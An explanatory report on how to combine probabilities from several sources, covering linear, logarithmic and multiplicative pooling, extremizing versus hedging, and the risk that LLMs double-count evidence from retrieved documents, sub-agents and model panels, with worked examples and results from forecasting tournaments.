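# Should AI systems extremize or hedge when combining independent evidence sources?

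## What it means to combine probabilities from several sources

Combining probabilities, which statisticians also call opinion pooling or forecast aggregation, means turning several sources' probabilities for one claim into a single probability. A climate panel has to do this when its members disagree about how likely a rise in temperature is, and a meteorologist has to do it when three hurricane models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hit. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do it when they answer one question from several documents or from other AI programs' reports.

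Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any source reports, so its base rate is 1/2. Two sources then each give it a probability of 2/3. If both read the same document, the second report repeats the first and the combined probability should be 2/3. If each has separate evidence, it should be 4/5. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the same numbers to point out that the two standard ways of averaging give 2/3 in both cases. The linear pool averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages them on another scale, explained below. Both give 2/3 because the average of two equal numbers is that number on any scale.

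In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, the philosophers Dietrich and List (2014) make the same distinction between shared and private information, and it leads them to restrict a rule that seems obvious. They accept that a group should adopt a probability all its members agree on if the members have all seen the same information. But suppose every member of a climate panel starts with a low probability that greenhouse gases have passed a critical threshold, and each arrives at 0.9 from private evidence. The panel as a whole then has more evidence than any member, so its probability should be above 0.9.

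### Odds, evidence and the base rate

The figure of 4/5 comes from working in odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false. A probability of 1/2 is odds of 1:1, and 2/3 is 2:1. Evidence multiplies odds. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then reads

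odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

Each source's odds went from 1:1 to 2:1, so its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two separate pieces of such evidence raise the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

The log-odds of a claim with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so on this scale separate pieces of evidence add.

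| | Base rate | One source | Two sources, same document | Two sources, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Odds | 1:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, so it combines two log-odds of 0.69 into 0.69. Neyman explains that this is the belief of an imaginary expert who received one piece of evidence of average strength. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would add the log-odds.

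Combining the sources' probabilities correctly requires knowing the base rate. If the base rate were 2/3, two sources that each reported 2/3 would add no evidence, and the combined probability would stay at 2/3. If the base rate were 4/5, each report of 2/3 would be evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Two independent reports would then lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, giving a combined probability of 1/2, which is lower than either source's own figure.

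Multiplying likelihood ratios also requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one source's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. This condition is stricter than requiring separate observations, as two of Neyman's coin examples show. In one, a coin is equally likely to land heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time, and the claim is that it is the two-thirds coin. Two observers watch different flips and both see heads. Someone who already knew which coin it was would learn nothing about the second flip from the first, so the ratios multiply and the probability of the claim is 4/5.

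In the other example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the claim is that tomorrow's flip will be heads. One observed head again justifies a probability of 2/3, but two heads from different flips justify only 3/4. Knowing the result of tomorrow's flip would not settle the coin's bias, so the first observation would still change the probability of the second. If tomorrow's flip is heads, a first observed head raises the chance of a second from 2/3 to 3/4. If it is tails, the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The second head therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, even though neither report was copied from the other.

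Agreement alone does not reveal dependence either, because good sources tend to agree even when neither copies the other. With the two-thirds coin, both observers see heads in 5 cases out of 18, slightly more than the one in four expected by chance, because both flips depend on which way the coin is biased.

### Calibration and scores

A source is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true. The average of two calibrated sources can be uncalibrated. Suppose each source has separate evidence and always gives either 2/3 or 1/3, as the coin-watchers do. Consider the claims to which the first source gives 2/3. The second source also gives 2/3 to five ninths of them, and 80% of those are true. It gives 1/3 to the other four ninths, where the two pieces of evidence cancel and half the claims are true. Overall, two thirds of the claims are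 true, matching the first source's probability. But when both sources give 2/3, their average is also 2/3, which is too low for claims that are true 80% of the time.

The Brier score measures such errors. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. When the evidence is separate, an answer of 4/5 has an expected score of 0.160 and an answer of 2/3 has 0.178. When the sources share a document, 2/3 has an expected score of 0.222 and 4/5 has 0.240. Either mistake raises the expected score by 0.018, the square of the difference between the two answers.

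The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Answering 2/3 when 4/5 is right lowers the score by 0.044 on average, while answering 4/5 when 2/3 is right lowers it by 0.049. The penalty grows steeply near certainty, and a forecaster who gave probability zero to something that then happened scores minus infinity.

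Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Some natural-looking scores are not. Neyman imagines paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Under a score like that, pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 looks like an improvement even without evidence to support it.

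### Extremizing, hedging and two other uses of the word

Extremizing means moving the pooled probability further from the base rate than the average of the sources, on the same side as that average. Hedging means leaving it at the average or moving it closer to the base rate, and moving it closer is also called anti-extremizing. In the two-source case, where the average is 2/3, an answer of 4/5 extremizes, 2/3 hedges, and 0.6 anti-extremizes. If the sources share a document, 2/3 is correct. The extremizing factor is the number that multiplies the average's distance from the base rate. In log-odds, moving from 2/3 (0.69) to 4/5 (1.39) is a factor of 2, and moving from 2/3 to the 3/4 of Neyman's second coin is a factor of about 1.6.

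This report measures how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, following *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Other work, such as *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), measures from one half. It counts a probability as extremized when it moves towards the nearer of 0 and 1, which makes 40% the less extreme forecast for Phoenix. The two definitions agree when the base rate is 1/2, which is one reason the running example is easy.

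In writing about language models, "hedging" often refers instead to underconfidence, where a single source gives a probability closer to the base rate than its own evidence warrants. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, complain that models "hedge toward 0.5". A model may give 0.6 to an event that should get 0.85, or 0.95 to one that is certain, on the grounds that unexpected things happen. The remedy is to move the forecast further from 0.5, even when there is only one source. If both sources in the running example had evidence worth 4/5 and reported 2/3 out of caution, the right answer would be 4/5 if they shared a document and 16/17, about 0.94, if their evidence was separate. A pooled figure can therefore be too low because the sources were underconfident or, separately, because the pooling did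 not account for the independence of their evidence.

Caution in a single forecast may also be correct. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a forecaster who has a few facts pointing strongly one way but says only 0.6 because other facts may exist. This caution can improve the forecaster's calibration. But if everyone says 0.6 based on different information, a person who knew all of it could be much more confident. The average is then too cautious even though each forecast was sound.

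Models do not always err towards caution, however. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than if they had forecast the base rate. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which had several models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, found both excessive caution and overconfidence. Every model's average forecast was too low, between 66% and 71%, when 75% of the trials were completed. But DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 on 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 it would have got by always forecasting the base rate. Extremizing DeepSeek's forecasts further would have made no sense. I would not assume that a given model is too cautious or too confident without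 looking at its record.

The third use of "hedging" is vague wording, such as "I think", "might" or "it is likely". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares such phrases with declining to answer and stating a number, two other ways a model can express doubt. Only the number can go into a pooling rule directly, and converting phrases into numbers is unreliable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its repeated answers that did not contradict the sentence, then averaged this for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, the averages differed from the model's confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one, which is about twice the distance between 2/3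 and 4/5. From here on, only the other two kinds of hedging matter, the pooled number and the underconfident forecast.

### Where AI systems pool

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) observes that language models now merge reports when they retrieve documents, seek consensus among several agents or consult a stored memory, and that these reports often come from one source. Double counting means treating such reports as independent evidence. To avoid it, a system has to determine what each report adds to those already counted.

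How to combine retrieved documents depends on where each got its facts. Five news pages that reword the same press release provide almost no more evidence than one, while a page with its own measurements may add a great deal. Shao and colleagues stress that a noisy report from a shared source still carries some new information, so counting each source only once can discard evidence. Labels are a weak guide to where a document's facts came from, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing in the conversation authenticates it.

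**Sub-agent reports** come from copies of a model that a lead model sends out to research parts of a question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that starts three to five sub-agents in parallel and combines their findings. In early versions, the lead agent gave them short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one sub-agent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A lead agent that treated these as three separate findings would have counted the 2025 work twice. Sub-agents that run different searches can still share a weakness. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose search-optimized content farms over more authoritative sources.

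**Repeated runs of one model** can add more evidence when each run gathers its own material. If the model sees the same material each time, another run mainly averages out the randomness in its answers. In the cancer-trial forecasts of *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, that randomness was usually small, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. DeepSeek was again the exception, with answers that jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials in a 150-trial subset. In Alur and colleagues' system, each run does its own search, so one run may find a fact that another missed. They report that single runs are unstable and that combining many is essential for the best accuracy. Ten runs that all give about 2/3 could therefore reflect one reading of one document or ten partly different searches.

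**Panels of different models** look more independent, since different companies train them. The AI search company Perplexity sells a feature called Model Council, which at launch sent each query to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and had another model merge the replies (*Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*). Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* advertises "a higher-confidence answer". Whether agreement among the models justifies that confidence depends on how differently they reason and what text they draw on. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models forecast the tournament's 104 matches and found that they "predict alike" and could not beat the betting market, although their calibration differed sharply. On questions like these, a fourth model that gives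 a probability of 2/3 adds much less evidence than a fourth independent source would.

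## Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and adding evidence

Suppose one source gives a claim a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.9, and the base rate is 1/2. The linear pool with equal weights is the average, 0.75. The logarithmic pool averages the two log-odds, 0.41 and 2.20, to get 1.30, which is a probability of 0.79. Multiplicative pooling adds both sources' evidence to the base rate. The odds of 3:2 and 9:1 multiply to 27:2, which is a probability of 0.93, higher than either source gave.

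In *Opinion Pooling*, a recent survey of such rules, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule works in every case. Each rule fits different assumptions about how the sources arrived at their probabilities.

The linear pool fits cases where exactly one source is right and nobody knows which. If one model gives 0.6 on one assumption, another gives 0.9 on the opposite assumption, and the two assumptions are equally likely, the probability of the claim is 0.75. A forum post, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the plain average for this situation. Its example is two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from transformer-like methods and the other from emulated beings.

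The same story explains an odd result that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) cite against linear pooling in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. One adviser gives each of two coins a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both regard the flips as independent. Under the averaged probabilities, a head on the first coin raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. That is correct if one of the advisers is right about both coins, because the first head favours the adviser who gave heads the higher chance. It makes no sense if each adviser holds part of the evidence, as sources usually do.

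### One formula for the log-odds rules

The logarithmic and multiplicative rules are both cases of one formula, which Neyman calls the generalized logarithmic pool:

pooled log-odds = L₀ + w₁(L₁ − L₀) + w₂(L₂ − L₀) + …

Here L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of the sources' probabilities, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Each bracket is the difference between a source's log-odds and the base rate's, which measures that source's evidence.

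If the weights sum to 1, the formula averages the evidence. The L₀ terms then cancel, so the logarithmic pool doesn't need a base rate. If every weight is 1, the formula adds the evidence, which is the multiplicative rule. The base rate no longer cancels, because each source's probability already includes it and simply summing the log-odds would count it once per source. With a base rate of 0.3, the reports of 0.6 and 0.9 combine to 0.97. With a base rate of 0.8, they combine to 0.77, because the report of 0.6 is below the base rate and so is evidence against the claim.

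Sums in between credit the sources with partial independence:

| Weight on each source | Sum of weights | Result for 0.6 and 0.9, base rate 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.93 |

With equal weights, the sum of the weights is the extremizing factor, the number that multiplies the average log-odds. Easwaran and colleagues suggest estimating how many independent sources would carry the same information as the group, and using that number as the factor. If five sources carry as much information as three independent ones, the factor is 3 and each source gets a weight of 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated sources in general.

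A single source can also have a weight above 1. A report of 0.8 with a weight of 2 counts as 0.94, which treats the source as having undervalued its own evidence. An underconfident forecast needs this correction, though Easwaran and colleagues call the effect curious. A large sum of weights can therefore reflect a belief that the sources are independent, that they are too cautious, or both.

Adding evidence works on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. The reports of 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.1 and 0.4 above a base rate of 1/2. Adding both distances to the base rate gives a probability of exactly 1, and doing the same with 0.7 and 0.9 gives 1.1.

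The logarithmic pool is often more extreme than the linear pool (0.79 versus 0.75 here), and some authors call switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool extremizing. In this report, the logarithmic pool counts as an average with a factor of 1, so the switch alone is not extremizing.

### The veto of a source at 0 or 1

Log-odds run from minus infinity at a probability of 0 to plus infinity at 1. Under either log-odds rule, a source with any positive weight that reports 0 therefore forces the pooled probability to 0, unless another such source reports 1, in which case the pooled probability is undefined. Dietrich and List define both rules only for sources that give every possibility a probability above 0.

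Reports close to 0 have nearly the same power. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, combine a report of 0.1% with one of 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. They prefer the lower figure, arguing that a calibrated source needs very strong evidence to report 0.1%, while a report of 50% contains no evidence either way.

This defence depends entirely on the source being calibrated. Suppose nine sources report 0.9 and a tenth reports one in a million. The logarithmic pool is 0.64. If the tenth reports one in a billion instead, the pool falls to 0.48, and the multiplicative result, with a base rate of 1/2, falls from 0.997 to 0.28. The linear pool is 0.81 in both cases. A source would need a very long track record to show that it can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, yet the logarithmic and multiplicative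 results depend heavily on the difference.

Neyman and Roughgarden run into the same problem when they try to learn the sources' weights from past performance. If the sources may be miscalibrated, one wrong forecast made with near certainty can give the pool such a large loss that no learning method is guaranteed to recover. Assuming calibration, they prove that their method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights.

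Language models do give such answers, as DeepSeek did for most of the cancer trials described earlier. A system that pools log-odds has to cap these reports first, and the cap determines how much they count. With a floor of 1%, adding a tenth source that reports 0 to the other nine gives a logarithmic pool of 0.82.

### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

Philosophers and statisticians often choose between pooling rules by listing axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. One axiom, external Bayesianity, requires that when everyone sees the same new evidence, updating each source's probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Madansky proposed the axiom in 1964, and Genest showed in 1984 that logarithmic pooling satisfies it.

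A companion axiom for private evidence, individualwise Bayesianity, requires the pooled result to be the same whether one source learns a fact before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List proved that only multiplicative rules satisfy this axiom.

The table applies both tests to the reports of 0.6 and 0.9, using a fact that doubles the odds of the claim. The base rate stays at 1/2.

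| Rule | Before the fact | Pool, then learn it | Both sources learn it, then pool | Only the 0.6 source learns it, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| Logarithmic | 0.786 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| Multiplicative | 0.931 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.964 |

The logarithmic pool passes the first test, since 0.880 appears in both columns. It fails the second because it gives only half the proper weight to a fact that one of the two sources doesn't know. The multiplicative rule weights that private fact correctly but counts the shared one twice, once for each source that learned it.

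In the general formula, a fact that both sources learn adds the same amount to L₁ and L₂, so the pooled log-odds rise by that amount times the sum of the weights. This counts the fact exactly once only if the weights sum to 1. But if L₀ rises by the same amount, the bracketed terms don't change and the fact counts once, whatever the weights. In the example, moving the base rate from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the multiplicative result from 0.982 to 0.964. So an assistant that adds its sub-agents' evidence should include the evidence they all read in the base rate.

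Dietrich and List therefore recommend the logarithmic pool when the sources have the same information, and the multiplicative rule when each has only private information beyond a common background. They add that many cases fall in between. Neither rule is correct without adjustment when some of the sources share a fact or when their private evidence is correlated.

The linear pool fails both tests, but its pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities that the sources gave to that outcome. Dietrich and List report a theorem of Aczél and Wagner, and of McConway, that with more than two possible outcomes only linear pools have this property and also respect unanimity. This property makes pooling simple and prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions.

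The linear pool also discards information. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have almost ruled out the first two beds, but each gives the third bed 49.98%, so the linear pool does too. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. Adding the evidence, with an equal base rate for each bed, gives 99.8%.

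### Should unanimous sources fix the answer?

Both kinds of average return x when every source reports x. Lehrer and Wagner, defending linear pooling in 1983, wrote that the requirement to respect a consensus "comes immediately to mind". Easwaran and colleagues reject this requirement for someone updating on other people's probabilities, because it would mean that another source's agreement could never be evidence.

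Easwaran and colleagues take their main example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor works out the dose of a drug and, allowing for the chance of a slip, is 97% confident in it. A colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dose. The linear pool is 96.5%, so the first doctor would become less confident on learning that a colleague agreed. The multiplicative rule turns odds of about 32:1 and 24:1 into 776:1, or 99.9%. They call it synergy when the combined probability lies outside the range of the reports, as it does here.

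The argument in the example applies generally. If a colleague is more likely to report 0.8 when a claim is true than when it is false, hearing that report should raise a listener's probability for the claim, even if the listener is already at 0.8. However, the report must still be more likely if the claim is true after the listener has accounted for their own evidence. If the colleague read the same document and reasons the same way, the listener would expect a report of 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, so hearing it should not change their probability.

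How much the probability should rise depends on how the reports relate to the truth. Easwaran and colleagues describe a source that reports in tenths. If the claim is true, it reports 0.9 with probability 9/55 and 0.1 with probability 1/55; if the claim is false, these probabilities are swapped. A report of 0.9 then has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as its odds, so multiplying the odds is exactly right. Many other patterns of reporting give the same ratio. For example, a source could rarely report anything far from 0.5, as long as its few reports of 0.9 are nine times as common when the claim is true as when it is false.

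They offer the rule as a shortcut because applying Bayes' rule in full requires a probability for every combination of reports the sources might make. Two sources, two yes-or-no claims and probabilities in steps of 0.1 already give more than 300,000 cases.

Multiplying also gives the same answer in any order, while averaging reports one at a time does not. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging the first with the second, and the result with the third, gives 0.6. Averaging the first with the third, and the result with the second, gives 0.525. Averaging all three at once gives 0.533. The multiplicative rule with a base rate of 1/2 gives 0.63 every time. An assistant that reads its documents one after another can avoid the problem by weighting its running average by the number of reports already in it.

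Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, turned this into a stronger argument. Suppose a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning reads a columnist who says 80%, revises that probability, and adjusts related beliefs in proportion. The reader then reads a second column, about another race, and revises again. Pettigrew and Weisberg proved that, among rules meeting four conditions, only the multiplicative rule always leaves the reader with the same beliefs whichever column comes first. The rule must treat the reader and the columnist alike, have no sudden jumps, give 50% when both say 50%, and give a higher result to a reader who starts higher, at least when the columnist says 50%. In this example, the multiplicative rule gives the candidate a 73% chance, while splitting the difference gives 60%.

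They do not claim that the rule is always best, and the proof assumes that the rule's only inputs are the two probabilities, so the rule cannot account for where the columnists got their facts. If the second column repeats the first, multiplying counts the same evidence twice in either order. The theorem is a good reason to prefer multiplying to repeated averaging when the sources are separate, but it does not help determine whether they are separate.

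### Where adding evidence overshoots

Even separate evidence does not always justify a probability more extreme than the individual reports. Easwaran and colleagues give a counterexample to their own rule. Two people draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest land heads two thirds of the time. Each has separate evidence about which kind of coin it is, and each gives heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.69, which can't be right because no coin in the urn has more than a two-thirds chance of heads.

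Their remedy is to pool opinions about the coin instead of the flip. A probability of 0.6 for heads implies a probability of 0.6 that the coin is biased. Multiplying those two figures gives 0.69 for bias, and hence about 0.62 for heads (the article prints 0.63). Pooling over all four combinations of coin and result gives 0.71. The same reports lead to three different probabilities, depending on how one divides the possibilities.

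A better base rate helps only partly. If the urn contains equal numbers of each kind, the base rate for heads is 7/12, and adding the evidence from the two reports gives 0.62. But six independent reports of 0.6 would give 0.68, again above the limit. This happens because the reports, as with Neyman's second coin, are not conditionally independent given the flip.

The gap can be much wider when the sources have a lot of data. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who each watch a large number of different flips of one coin and then predict the next flip. The plain average of their predictions is nearly right. Suppose every possible bias was equally likely at first, and each person sees 70 heads in 100 flips. Each should give the next flip a 69.6% chance of heads. Someone who had seen all 200 flips would say 69.8%, so the best answer is almost exactly what both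 people said, even though their evidence is entirely separate. The multiplicative rule gives 84%.

Pooling their opinions about the coin's bias fixes this. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), crediting Dietrich, explains that the multiplicative rule then in effect adds one person's evidence to the other's. The logarithmic pool gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 flips and the other sees 30 in 100, it gives the opinion of someone who saw 50 in 100, although together they saw 100 in 200.

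The probability in the doctors' case can also have a ceiling. Suppose 2% of hospital charts give the wrong weight for the patient, and both doctors work from the chart. The probability that the dose is right cannot rise above about 98%, however many colleagues repeat the calculation and agree, because their agreement can rule out arithmetic mistakes but not an error in the chart they all used.

Before adding evidence, it helps to ask what the sources are unsure about. Separate pieces of evidence about whether a drug trial has already met its goal can take the probability close to 0 or 1. But if the question is whether a well-studied coin will land heads, more sources mainly improve the estimate of its chance of heads, and the pooled probability should settle at that chance.

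## Why an average of forecasts is often too cautious

Whoever combines forecasts seldom gets to inspect the evidence behind them. If only the probabilities are available, the usual choice is some kind of average, and the argument for extremizing that average has three premises:

1. Each forecaster is calibrated, given the evidence that forecaster has.
2. The forecasters have different evidence.
3. The person or program combining the forecasts sees only the numbers.

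If all three hold, the average will be too close to the base rate over many questions. For example, when both coin-watchers said 2/3, the claim was true 80% of the time. The same happens with any set of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree, and a short calculation gives the size of the shortfall.

### The variance argument

Let Y be 1 if a claim turns out true and 0 if false, and let X be the probability one forecaster gives the claim. Across questions, the variance Var(X) is the mean squared distance of X from its average, and the covariance Cov(Y, X) measures how much Y and X rise and fall together.

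If the forecaster is calibrated, Y averages x wherever X equals x. The average of X therefore equals the base rate, and replacing Y by X leaves the covariance unchanged. The covariance of X with itself is its variance, so

Cov(Y, X) = Var(X).

Now let A be the average of n such forecasts. Its covariance with Y is the average of the individual covariances, which is the mean of the forecasters' variances. The straight line that predicts Y from A with the lowest expected Brier score has the slope

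Cov(Y, A) / Var(A) = (mean variance of the forecasts) / (variance of their average).

This slope is the extremizing factor on the probability scale. Averaging smooths out differences between forecasters, so the average varies less than the individual forecasts do on average, unless everyone always gives the same number. The slope is 1 in that case and above 1 otherwise.

If the forecasts all have the same variance and any two of them have correlation r, the slope becomes

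n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between the forecasts themselves across questions, which differs from the correlation of their errors once the truth is known. The coin-watchers agree on five ninths of questions and disagree on the rest, so r is 1/9. With two forecasts the factor is 1.8. When both say 2/3, the average is 1/6 above the base rate of 1/2, and 1.8 times 1/6 is 0.3, which gives 0.8. (The factor was 2 for the same case in log-odds. The scales differ, but the answer is the same.)

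Adding forecasters increases the factor much less when their forecasts are strongly correlated. At r = 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two forecasters and 1.82 for ten, and it never exceeds 2 however many are added.

A straight line is only an approximation. With ten coin-watchers the factor is 5, which would turn a unanimous 2/3 into an impossible probability of 1.33. The correct odds are 1,024:1, a probability of 0.999. The calculation shows which way the average errs and roughly by how much, but it is safer to make the correction in log-odds.

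Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks what they call sharpness, so it stays too near the base rate. To correct this, they pass the average through a curve fitted to past outcomes.

In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the proof to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth and explain the result through variance. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about the question always gives the base rate, and one who knows more gives forecasts that vary more. Someone with the whole group's information should therefore give forecasts that vary at least as much as those of its best-informed member. But an average of the group's forecasts never varies more than those of its most variable member. They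 add that medians also tend to reduce variance, so switching from the mean to the median does not solve the problem.

One simulation shows how much the results depend on overlap in what forecasters know. Five forecasters predicted a number, and each knew between 12% and 20% of everything that determined it. When their knowledge didn't overlap, they knew 80% between them, but the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.72, not much better than the best single forecaster's 0.80. Extremizing the average by a fitted factor of 5.0 cut the error to 0.20, practically the best possible.

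In a second simulation, the five forecasters shared most of what they knew, so together they had only 32% of the information. The fitted factor dropped to 1.3, and extremizing lowered the error only to 0.78, from 0.79 for the best weighted average. The best possible combination had an error of 0.68. It added four of the forecasts and subtracted three times the fifth. The fifth forecaster knew only what all five knew, so the subtraction removed the extra copies of that shared information. An extremized average can't do this because it never gives a forecast a negative weight.

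### Noise and missing information

The variance argument assumes calibrated forecasters, but people's forecasts also contain noise. Baron and colleagues found that moving averaged forecasts closer to 0 or 1 improved their Brier scores. At first they suspected this was entirely because of noise, whose effect is lopsided near the ends of the probability scale. If the best available probability is 0.9, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 0.1 but downwards by as much as 0.9, so errors pull the average towards the middle.

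Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9:1, and forecasters' errors multiply or divide the odds by 6. One forecaster says 54:1, or 0.98, and another says 1.5:1, or 0.6. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities, is 0.79, which is too cautious. The logarithmic pool, which averages their log-odds, is exactly 0.9 because errors that are symmetric in log-odds cancel. With many forecasters, the median also avoids this excess caution, provided that as many err upwards as downwards.

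But Baron and colleagues found that the median needed extremizing too. Noise couldn't account for that, so they added to their model the allowance for missing information described earlier. This allowance multiplies the log-odds that a forecaster's own facts seem to justify by a number c below 1. If c is one half, facts that seem to justify 0.9 produce a forecast of 0.75. When everyone does this, the mean, the median and the average of the log-odds all stay near 0.75. Multiplying the log-odds by 1/c, here 2, restores 0.9.

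So only the allowance for missing information is a reason to extremize an average of log-odds, and it is a good reason only if the group's members hold the missing facts between them. If they have all read the same three articles, each is right to stop at 0.75, and so is the group. Extremizing also doesn't help much when the missing information is something nobody can get. Baron and colleagues expect questions with a lot of this uncertainty to need less extremizing, since forecasters who know there is nothing more to find out have less reason to move their forecasts toward 0.5.

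They used simulations to test whether one formula could correct for both effects. For the median, the best factor was exactly 1/c, whatever the amount of noise. For the mean, the best factor rose with the noise, but multiplying the mean's log-odds by a single factor still recovered the right probabilities to within about 0.005. They also report, from unpublished data, that making each forecast more extreme before averaging did worse than making the average more extreme. One likely reason is that adjusting each forecast also exaggerates those on the wrong side of 0.5.

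### What the forecasting tournaments found

Most of the evidence on human forecasters comes from tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Satopää (2023), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, counts four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which over 20,000 forecasters made more than a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The questions were about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers who recruited thousands of volunteers.

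Baron and colleagues used data from the project's first year, when 1,973 people answered an average of 47 questions each. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they split the forecasters by how expert they rated themselves on each question. They then looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score when it multiplied the log-odds, which are zero at a probability of one half.

| Self-rated expertise | Type of average | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
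|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits their account. The mean needed more correction than the median in both groups, as it should if noise pulls the mean inwards. The less expert forecasters needed more correction than the experts, presumably because they thought they were missing more information. Under the model, the extremizing factors for the medians imply that the experts kept about 56% of the log-odds that their facts seemed to justify, while the less expert forecasters kept about 43%. More surprisingly, the less expert group's mean was worse than the experts' before extremizing but better afterwards.

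These gains are somewhat overstated. Baron and colleagues chose each factor on the same questions they used to score it, and they left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half. Extremizing does the most harm on questions like that. Their printed margins of error, 0.03 to 0.09, also understate the uncertainty. They measure how much the factor varies when one question at a time is dropped, which hardly changes a fit to 80-odd questions. The usual conversion to a standard error multiplies them by about nine, giving roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Factors as high as 2.43 and 3.08 are still hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between the two groups is much less certain.

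Averaging forecasts in log-odds tests the missing-information account more cleanly, because noise near 0 and 1 matters much less. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) did this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule extremizes the logarithmic pool by a single fitted factor, so there is little risk of overfitting. According to later forum discussions, the best values of this factor were between 1.161 and 3.921. All of these are above 1, so even an average of log-odds was too cautious, but the correction needed ranged from slight to very large.

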